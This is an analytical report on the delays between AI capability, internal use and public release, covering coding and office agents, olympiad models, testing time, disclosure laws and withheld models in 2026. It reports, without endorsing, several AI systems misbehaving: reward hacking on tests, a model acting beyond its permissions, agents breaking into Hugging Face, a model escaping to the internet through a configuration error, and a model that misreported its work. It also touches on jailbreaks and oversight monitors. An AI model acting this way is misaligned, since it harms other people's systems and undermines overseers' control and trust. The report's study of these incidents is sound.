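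Anthropic's launch post for computer use doesn't mention RL. In a companion post, the company said it had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill had carried over to other programs. The launch therefore shows when the product was released, but it can't safely be counted as a case of RL reaching the market.

### From coding agents to office agents

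Agents that worked for hours first reached customers in coding. Claude Code, which works from a programmer's command line, came out in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said that in early tests Claude Code finished jobs in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. The company disclosed the use of RL indirectly. In the model's system card, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the general problem, and attributed this to reward hacking during RL.

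By the time Claude Code became generally available in May, Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude 4, which Anthropic said could work continuously for several hours. The 87 days therefore measure how long the product was in preview, not how long a given ability took to reach users, because the best model in the product at general availability was not in it when the preview began.

In May 2025, OpenAI released the first version of Codex. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 trained with RL on real programming tasks, and a job usually took between one and 30 minutes. Four months later, on 15 September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex and said that in testing it had worked on its own for more than seven hours at a time. Plus subscribers could use it that day, three weeks before OpenAI removed Codex's preview label.

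Once a product exists, its developer can put a better model into it on the day the model is released, without another preview. A new training method that makes coding agents better at long jobs can therefore reach customers through existing products, which RLHF could not do in 2017.

Extending the same technology to people who don't program took about another year. Claude Cowork, which applies Claude Code's technology to documents and files, appeared 322 days after Claude Code's preview. ChatGPT Work, which has Codex technology built in, appeared 419 days after the Codex preview. The time needed to write the software can't explain a gap that long, since an Anthropic engineer said that the Cowork team built its first version in about a week and a half. Better models, connections to office software and growing confidence that customers wanted such a product probably all contributed, but there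 is no good way to tell how much of the delay each accounts for.

Even ChatGPT Work's near-zero interval excludes a period of limited use before launch. SiliconANGLE reported that staff at Nvidia, Zapier, Virgin Atlantic and other firms had used it for some time in a beta test, including to prepare for Nvidia's GTC 2026 conference. If this was the main GTC event in March, the test began at least 16 weeks before launch. The Standard reported that the underlying model, GPT-5.6, also came out late because the US government had asked for a delay on national security grounds.

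OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours but does not describe how the company trained GPT-5.6 to do so. The launch material for Cowork, the Agents API and Dots also does not mention RL. The most recent products are therefore good evidence of how quickly developers make an agent available, but not of how quickly a particular training method reaches the market.

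The claimed task lengths aren't directly comparable either. A deep research query ran for 5 to 30 minutes and was supposed to replace many hours of human work. The seven hours claimed for GPT-5-Codex are the time the model spent working. Dots are "always-on", but that can mean doing many short tasks, such as checking prices every morning for a month. Even human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty. When OpenAI tested deep research on expert-level tasks, the success rate correlated more closely with a task's estimated economic value than with the hours it would take a person.

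### The olympiad models of July 2025

OpenAI announced one long-reasoning model well before anyone could buy its abilities. On 19 July 2025 it said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or other tools. Three former medallists, whom OpenAI asked to mark the proofs, found that it had solved five of the six problems and gave it 35 points out of 42.

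The result bears directly on long-horizon RL. A proof several pages long can't be verified with the simple checkers that reasoning RL had relied on. Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited the result to new techniques in general-purpose RL and more computing when the model runs. His colleague Noam Brown said that the model could think for hours and that the techniques helped with tasks that are hard to verify.

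Wei also said that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, a different model, came out 19 days later. OpenAI does not appear to have sold the olympiad model under any name, so its model interval is censored, or has no end if the company retired it.

On 21 July, Google announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, whose answers the olympiad's own coordinators had marked. It, too, credited new RL techniques for multi-step reasoning. Google released Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan 11 days later, on 1 August, but this was a faster variant that Google rated at bronze-medal level on the same problems. The gold-medal version, which needed hours for a hard problem, went to a small group of mathematicians.

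The table shows when outsiders got comparable abilities.

| Release | Reported level on the 2025 problems | Who could use it | Days after OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | Bronze | Google's top subscription tier | 13 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | Gold | Anyone with the hardware to run it | 131 |
| Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, 12 February 2026 | Gold | Google's top subscription tier | 208 |

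The ability took roughly four to seven months to be released, so "several months" was a fair forecast, even though OpenAI apparently never released its own model. Neither gold-level release meets the definition of general availability, since DeepSeek published a model to download and Google sold access through one expensive plan. The later scores are also somewhat suspect because the problems and their solutions had been public since July.

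Some of this ability was already on sale. Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported five correct solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model any customer could use. They had the model write a proof, then repeatedly check it for errors and correct them. Their first version gave the model a short hint on two problems. A better harness and a large computing bill could evidently make up much of the difference between an ordinary model and an experimental one. Customers were waiting partly for the same result at an acceptable price and speed.

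### What METR's time horizons can and can't date

METR's time horizons don't show when cases like these began, because METR plots each model at its public release date, even if it tested the model earlier. For example, METR examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 but published the result on release day. The olympiad model, which existed by July 2025 and could reason for hours, is not on the chart.

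Researchers could estimate the internal lag from horizons if developers published them for unreleased models. If a company's best internal model had a horizon of eight hours and its best public model had one of four, the internal model would be one doubling ahead. That is seven months at the long-run rate METR found, or under four months if horizons grow tenfold a year. In general, the lead is T × log₂(H₁/H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are the internal and public horizons and T is the doubling time. This lead in capability would match the eventual delay only if the company later released a model as good as the internal one and the trend held.

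With public data alone, the measure can help date a later step, from a capable public model to a product that ordinary workers can use. METR estimated the time horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Codex, using a version of o3, launched one month after that release, Claude Cowork nine months after it, and ChatGPT Work nearly fifteen months after it. Even for this step the comparison is loose, because METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks at a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time may be of little use to an office worker who has to check every result.

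### When the product is the bottleneck

OpenAI's Dots are the best evidence of a delay that did not come from waiting for a model. Dots are agents that each have their own cloud computer and can look for useful work without a new instruction. OpenAI launched them at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. They ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already used in sample code for its Agents API on 10 September. Developers could therefore build agents on the same model nearly three weeks before Dots launched.

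Most ChatGPT users still had to wait for Dots. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* reported that the first release covered Pro and Business Premium subscribers in some countries, with a beta for large organisations whose administrators switched it on. On 19 November OpenAI added Business Standard customers and began testing Dots with a small number of Plus subscribers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reported that in December OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers and extended it to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

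OpenAI didn't give a single reason for the wait, but permissions were probably a large part of it. A Tom's Guide reviewer who couldn't get access on a Plus account concluded in *OpenAI just launched Dots* that the safeguards made the caution reasonable. When a Dot looks for work unprompted, it can read the user's connected apps but can't change them. Users decide which actions need approval, and an automatic review checks actions that could affect accounts or share information. Business Standard added that permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent.

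OpenAI kept working on these controls during the rollout. InfoCity reported that, with the December expansion, Dots followed complex instructions better and had a reworked system for confirming important actions. The improvement in following instructions may well involve changes to the model, and Engadget mentioned that Dots could by then also run on GPT-6.1 Terra. So the model mattered somewhat, but the lack of a capable one can't explain why Plus subscribers waited two or three months.

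Agents also need software and computers to run on. Olivier Godement, OpenAI's head of product for developers, told VentureBeat in March 2025 (*OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK*) that planning and other long-horizon tasks had been among the biggest limitations before reasoning models. The company said that as this obstacle shrank, developers lacked the tools to turn models into dependable products. OpenAI took another year and a half to supply them. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (April 2026) introduced a standard harness and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything else. In September, OpenAI began running the Codex harness for outside developers through its new Agents API.

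A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that runs for hours will exceed that limit, so the harness has to condense the earlier part of the session while keeping what the agent still needs. It also divides work between subagents, recovers from interruptions and loads tools only when the agent needs them. Ciridae, a customer quoted by OpenAI, said its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when it moved to the Agents API. This is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the testimonial, but it fits what Chen and colleagues found about harnesses.

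Before the Agents API came out, OpenAI had already published the code of the Codex harness, and a capable team could run it on its own machines. The 16-month gap between the Codex preview and the Agents API was therefore a wait for a convenient version, which matters most to firms without such a team.

Price also causes delay, though companies often limit use instead of postponing a launch. OpenAI temporarily raised the limits for Dots, its personal agents, on the Plus plan. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported that Plus and Pro had different daily caps, though OpenAI would not fully disclose the details for lower tiers. Enterprise customers could use Dots free until 13 January 2027. OpenAI's earlier workspace agents, which automate tasks for business teams, were also free at first, until 6 May 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace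 Agents in ChatGPT*. A free period lets a company launch on time, but it delays finding out whether customers think a long-running agent is worth the price.

Smaller models can shorten this kind of wait, as o4-mini did for deep research. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the smallest version of GPT-5.6 could complete a task about as well as the largest at a fifth of the cost. He said he had not seen small models complete such tasks before.

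Delays caused by poor reliability are the hardest to attribute, because better training and better surrounding software both improve reliability. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a service for deploying agents in large companies, it said that businesses no longer needed proof that agents could work and now needed them to be dependable. It argued that this takes testing, monitoring and staff who know how to deploy agents, as well as a model. OpenAI was selling those things, but Operator's record supports the point. Operator found the right concert hall eight times in ten with careful instructions and three times in ten without them. Fixing that requires a better model, a better interface or both, and the launch date alone can't show which one the developer was waiting for.

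## Developers' records of how long finished models stay internal

A launch date doesn't show how long the model behind a product had been ready. Outsiders depend on developers to say when training ended and when staff began using the model, and developers say little about either. The few dated statements suggest that models were released one to seven months after the main part of training. The time between finishing the final version and releasing it was shorter, in some cases perhaps only days.

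How long a finished language model stays internal depends on which date counts as its finish. Post-training can continue for months after pre-training ends, producing a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Staff and testers can use a checkpoint long before the final version exists. In order from longest wait to shortest, the wait before release can be counted from the end of pre-training, from the first use by staff, or from the day the developer stops changing the model. People who quote a figure rarely specify which starting date they used.

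### GPT-4

The best-documented wait between training and release is GPT-4's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months (195 to 225 days) later, on 14 March 2023.

OpenAI (2023) also said in its launch post that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. *GPT 4*, a reference page about the model, quotes OpenAI's technical paper as giving eight months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Counting every calendar month from August to March gives eight. The six months may cover a narrower set of tasks, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

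OpenAI released a later version of GPT-4 than the August model. The system card compares GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but given few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, which behaved much more safely in most cases. OpenAI trained the released model partly on feedback from users of ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. Post-training must therefore have continued into at least December, so OpenAI had the released version for at most three and a half months before launch, and possibly much less. It ran internal adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March, four days before the release.

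Some outsiders also had access throughout. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe the model in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, who used both early versions and later ones with safeguards still in development. So OpenAI spent most of the seven months testing and retraining GPT-4 rather than simply holding back a finished product.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The only record for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was in a position to know. In late January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which means it took place between late January and late April 2024.

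By then Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original in June 2024 and an upgraded version in October, when it also released computer use. The table shows the wait before each release.

| Version | Training ended 12 months before the essay | Training ended 9 months before the essay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 5 months | 2 months |
| October 2024 | 9 months | 6 months |

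Readers have therefore drawn estimates of anywhere from two to nine months from the remark. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months after GPT-4, which points to June 2024 and narrows the range to two to five months.

The phrase "9-12 months" is also ambiguous. Amodei may have been giving an approximate date, or he may have meant that training began twelve months earlier and ended nine months earlier. On the second reading, the wait was about two months. When users ask the model where its training data ends, it answers April 2024, which weakly supports a short wait. Models are unreliable sources about themselves, but if that date is right, pre-training can't have finished before April and the wait was under three months.

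Amodei probably meant that Sonnet's pre-training had ended, since he was comparing Sonnet with DeepSeek-V3, a model he describes as almost purely pre-trained. In that case, the two to five months include post-training. If post-training took six weeks, for example, the finished model stayed internal for between two weeks and three and a half months. If he meant that all training had ended, the finished model stayed internal for the full two to five months.

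If Amodei was counting from the end of pre-training, Sonnet's two to five months look clearly shorter than GPT-4's seven. But if he meant the end of post-training, the right comparison is with GPT-4's final version, which stayed internal for at most three and a half months, and Sonnet's time may not have been shorter.

Amodei mentioned Sonnet's training date to argue that DeepSeek had only matched American models seven to ten months older, not to document a release delay. Dating Sonnet by its training makes Anthropic's lead look larger than counting from its release, which came about six months before DeepSeek-V3's. His purpose is no reason to think the date is wrong, but it helps explain why he gave it so loosely.

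In the same essay, Amodei describes a shorter interval for a DeepSeek model. He says DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024 and released it in late December, about a month before he wrote. V3 therefore reached the public less than two months after training, and perhaps within weeks. Amodei was describing a competitor's model, so this is weaker evidence than a developer's statement about its own.

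### GPT-5.5

On 24 March 2026 The Information reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff that the company had completed the "initial development" of its next major model, codenamed Spud. The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, described this as the end of pre-training and added that Altman expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Spud to paying subscribers as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 30 days after The Information's report.

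Thirty days is a minimum, and the real interval was probably longer, because Altman said that the work was complete but, as far as anyone has reported, not when OpenAI had completed it. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had tested the model for several weeks before the release. If "several" means three, they had a usable version by 2 April, nine days after the report about Altman's announcement. Nine days is very little time to turn a newly pre-trained model into something people can work with, so either pre-training had ended well before 24 March, or "initial development" included some post-training and The Decoder's wording was too specific.

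The 30 days apply to subscribers using GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex. Developers using OpenAI's API waited longer because the company was still adding cybersecurity safeguards for API access.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

Anthropic has confirmed that its staff used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 before customers did, but gave no dates. For Opus 4.6, staff had snapshots from late-stage training. For Opus 4.7, Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying it used versions of the model "substantially internally before deploying it". He also quotes OpenAI's documentation, which mentions internal use of "a pre-final version" of GPT-5.5.

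Nobody can calculate an interval from these statements, but they confirm that internal use overlaps with training. A forecaster who adds together separate periods for training, internal use and testing will count some weeks two or three times.

A developer's staff don't always have a better model than its customers. In a risk report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. By 24 February, customers no longer had the best model, because staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

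The table collects the dated records.

| Model | Earliest dated milestone | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "Finished training", August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4, final version | Still in training after 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Under 3.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, between late January and late April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Training, November and December 2024 | Late December 2024 | Under 2 months |
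| GPT-5.5 | "Initial development" complete by 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 1 month |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Staff use during late-stage training, undated | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Staff use before release, undated | April 2026 | Unknown |

The intervals appear to shrink after GPT-4, and the change may be real, but the comparison covers only four models from three companies and uses different starting points. GPT-5.5's figure is only a minimum, and its true interval could easily match Sonnet's.

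For long-horizon agents, intervals counted from the end of pre-training are also too long, because the ability comes from long-horizon RL, which developers apply later, during post-training. If pre-training ended in January, RL made the agent good at day-long tasks in April, and the company released it in May, customers waited one month for the ability, not the four months counted from pre-training. For models that developers release, the wait from working ability to sale is probably closer to the lower figures in the table. The table doesn't include models that developers hold back.

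### How long developers spend on testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), who were OpenAI staff or outside testers (*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for GPT-4 but less than a week for some recent models, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

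The report also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of final models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

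Automation could well make some testing faster without making it worse, since a program can run in hours a set of questions that would take people weeks. It helps less with open-ended probing by experts, which made up much of the outside testing of GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's answer how much testing the company lost, or check whether each checkpoint was close enough to the final model.

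Testers can have just a few days to examine a model that customers have been waiting months for. OpenAI released o3 within a week of the Financial Times report, almost four months after it first showed the model's results. The GPT-4 figure covers repeated rounds of testing and retraining, whereas a tester's deadline of a few days may cover only one round near the end.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They write that companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, and that this period has become shorter. Their examples are roughly six months for GPT-4 and three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. But they acknowledge in a note that the three weeks are only the time that METR, an outside group, had access to GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI may have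 been testing the model for much longer. The two figures therefore measure different things, since the six months cover OpenAI's whole process for GPT-4.

From what is known, finished models stay internal for "weeks or months." Delaney and colleagues' best-dated recent example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for six weeks before the company announced it. They think recent models were probably used internally for less time than GPT-4, but say the exact length is often unknown.

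The Financial Times report provides good evidence that formal safety testing at OpenAI took little time by early 2025. If a model still took months to reach customers, most of that time went to something else, such as further training, reducing the cost of running the model, or deciding when to launch. Shortening the tests further would then have brought the release forward by only a few days.

### Frequent releases and long waits can coexist

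OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, describes a market in which models increasingly change through continuous, incremental updates. The six-week gap between releases does not by itself show how long each model stayed inside the company.

A company can have several models in development at once. In a steady state, the average number of models in the pipeline equals the release rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. A company that releases a model every six weeks would average one model in the pipeline if each spent six weeks there, and about four if each spent six months. Customers would see the same release schedule in both cases. To calculate the time in the pipeline from the release rate, one would also need the number of unreleased models, which companies don't publish.

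There is good evidence that developers have more than one model in the pipeline at once. Less than three weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, Altman told staff that the initial development of GPT-5.5 was complete. Pre-training a large model usually takes months (*GPT 4* puts GPT-4's main training run at May to August 2022), so OpenAI was almost certainly developing GPT-5.5 while it prepared GPT-5.4 for sale. Anthropic made Opus 4.7 generally available on 16 April 2026, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, while Mythos Preview was still not generally available. By the autumn, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page had updates on several GPT-6 models, including Astra, Terra, Sol and Luna.

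Amodei wrote in his essay that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that aren't ready yet, or that took more than one try to get right. Release counts leave out these models too, so a company could release small updates every few weeks while its largest model stayed internal for a year.

Frequent updates can also make a long delay harder to see. Suppose a company finishes pre-training a model in January and sells improved versions of it in April, June and August. The releases are two months apart, but pre-training ended seven months before the August version. The delay for that version could be counted as two months for the latest improvement or seven for the underlying model.

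Frequent releases give companies a reason to wait less. If a model will be out of date six weeks after launch, holding it for an extra month uses up much of the time it could have earned money as the company's best product. Competitors add to the pressure, and Axios noted that GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model. These pressures make a shorter wait plausible for ordinary updates, but they are much weaker evidence about a new kind of agent, because the company can keep earning money from updates to its existing products while it works on the agent.

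### What disclosure rules could add

New laws on internal use could eventually fill some of these gaps, though legislators designed them to address risk rather than to measure delays. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also review their safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, as substantially identical.

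Both laws call for reports on internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If each report listed the models in use, regulators could estimate only roughly how long each one stayed internal. A model listed as unreleased in two consecutive quarterly reports would have been internal for between three and nine months. A model that staff used for six weeks before release would have slightly less than an even chance of appearing at all, and one used for 30 days would have about a one-in-three chance.

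However, developers may not have to list their models. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Californian and New York rules require confidential risk summaries, without the underlying evaluation data, and provide no independent way to check them. Neither law defines "extensively", so developers have some freedom to decide when internal use begins to count. New York also requires developers to register, but registration identifies the companies and not their unreleased models.

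The EU's rules could produce a more useful record for models that reach the market. When companies that have signed its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI place a model on the market, they must give the European AI Office a report describing how they have used it, including in developing other models. If the reports included dates, the AI Office could calculate how long signatories had used each model internally before releasing it. The record would still omit models that companies never release, which are the censored cases most needed to estimate a base rate. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers purely internal deployment.

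Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a new risk report whenever they begin using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would directly show when internal use began, even for a model that never went on sale. Outside forecasters could use this information only if most of it became public, which the laws do not require, so publication currently depends on the developer. Anthropic published the date staff first had Mythos Preview, so outsiders can calculate how long it stayed internal, but they cannot yet do this for Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

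## Models delayed, restricted or withheld in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back, restricted or cancelled several of their most capable models and publicly explained why. The waits that outsiders can measure ran from about a week to three and a half months. Some were caused by problems the companies found in a model's behaviour or abilities, others by security work, a government request or a model that fell short of the company's own standard. The waits aren't directly comparable, because a two-week pause in training doesn't necessarily delay a product by two weeks.

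### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof.

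OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner, not a system built for mathematics. Two months later, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI added that it had trained the model for long-running tasks and meant it to work by itself for very long periods. The model is therefore the closest match to long-horizon RL among the year's delayed models, although OpenAI didn't explain in either post how much of the ability came from RL.

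A limited number of staff were using the model under monitoring when it began taking actions outside its permissions. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company cut off access, reworked the model and its safeguards, and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this model to retain them.

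The biggest change was to monitoring. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, but over hours or days a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it until the user has reviewed what happened. When the company replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited internal access after these tests.

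OpenAI did not say when the pause began or ended, but on 20 July it said that staff had been using the model again for several weeks. If "several" means at least three, access returned by 29 June. In that case, the pause lasted less than six weeks if it began after the May announcement. Staff may well have been using the model before May, so the pause could have started earlier and lasted longer.

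Customers still had no access to the model when the July post came out, 61 days after the geometry result. OpenAI gave it no product name or release date in either post, so it is hard to tell whether the company has since sold it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is an obvious candidate for a descendant because it can also do some research mathematics. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Astra had helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. But a similar ability doesn't prove a shared origin, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), two September posts about Astra's safety, do not mention the geometry model. The safe entry is therefore a minimum of 61 days, with no assumption about whether the model was on sale by December.

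### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company announced the model in early April but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, gives a similar account. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had not required the restriction, so the decision was a judgement about this particular model.

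On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the general public. This was 105 days after staff had the early version of Mythos Preview and about two months after the announcement.

Caution accounts for only part of those 105 days. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But staff had only an early version in February, and it would have needed more training and testing anyway. If that work would normally have taken 30 days, the least that GPT-5.5 needed after its initial development, caution added about 75 days; if it would have taken 60, caution added about 45.

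Fable 5 was off sale for about 18 days, though neither that figure nor the exact cause is confirmed. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reported that people apparently got around the model's guardrails shortly after its release, and that a dispute between Anthropic and the US government followed. The article described the cautious rollout as justified and the sequence of events as somewhat unclear. A forecaster can date general availability from 9 June or from the day Fable 5 returned permanently. The later date is more relevant to a business that wants to build on the model, and it adds at least the length of the suspension to the delay.

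Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos, Freedom Bunker reported. Seven months after the April announcement, the public still could not use any model named Mythos.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after the US government had asked it to wait on national security grounds. The Standard reported that the delay happened in June but did not give the original launch date. The request delayed the release by 9 to 38 days if OpenAI had planned to launch in June, or by about a week or less if it had planned to launch in early July.

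The GPT-5.6 delay is hard to use in a forecast because the length of such a delay depends on officials as well as the company. The record doesn't show what OpenAI had to do, if anything, before the government dropped its objection. A developer can estimate how long its own security work will take much better than how long it will take to satisfy officials.

### GPT-6 Astra

A security breach in July contributed to delays in GPT-6 Astra's development. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, but it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including part of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, add monitoring and raise its alignment standards. It also held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra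 until 28 August, when it restarted the biggest of them.

Astra's cybersecurity abilities caused the other delay. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

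The designation required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse disallowed cyber requests more reliably. In a test using attempts to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks" while it did this work, but did not say by how many days the launch was delayed.

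On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days". Developers waited a week at most, since OpenAI was using Astra in sample code for its Agents API by 10 September. The exact day for ordinary subscribers is less certain, but Pro subscribers had Astra by 29 September, when OpenAI launched its Dots agents on the model.

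### Releasing part of a model

The widely released version of Astra refuses many requests for advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got access to those capabilities first, with a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos has a similar effect. Restricting access this way lets a company sell a model for programming or office work before deciding how to handle its most dangerous uses.

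This gives one model two release dates. The restricted version's date is the right one for forecasting when a business will be able to buy a capable office agent, but it would be badly wrong for forecasting access to the full cybersecurity abilities, which may stay with selected customers indefinitely.

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for attack code and leave its other skills mostly intact, but long-horizon ability is harder to separate. Customers pay for the same persistence that gets an agent into trouble, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't do a day's work. OpenAI let customers have this persistence in Astra and monitored the model's actions in all outside use involving tools, which it said took significant computing power.

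The monitoring also makes the product less useful for long jobs. OpenAI warned that its checks might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent can continue. Through the API, the task stops, so a false alarm could end an overnight run hours before the developer notices. OpenAI planned to reduce such interruptions over time, so a long-horizon agent may become fully useful only some time after it becomes available.

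### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI's second training pause of the year began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India reported that the incident took place on 20 September and that OpenAI had announced the wider pause by 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access for the models in training.

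OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. According to Bloomberg (2026), OpenAI itself said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

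That explanation covers both safety and quality. An agent that exceeds its instructions does its job badly and puts other people's systems at risk, and one that misreports its work is hard to trust with anything important. A company could treat safety and quality defects in a chatbot as separate problems with different deadlines, but in an agent that works unsupervised they are often the same defect, so classifying a delay as one or the other is partly a matter of judgment. Here the company's wording is more consistent with a model that failed to meet a standard than with the discovery of a new danger.

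OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1. The delay for customers was probably shorter, because the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, which would make the delay 17 to 47 days. Customers may also have received a better model than the one they had been waiting for. OpenAI did not withhold the whole 6.1 generation, since by November its Dots agents could run on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

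OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new Astra as a model for customers' hardest projects. The company offers it in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, its main products for long tasks, so existing users got the improved model without a separate launch.

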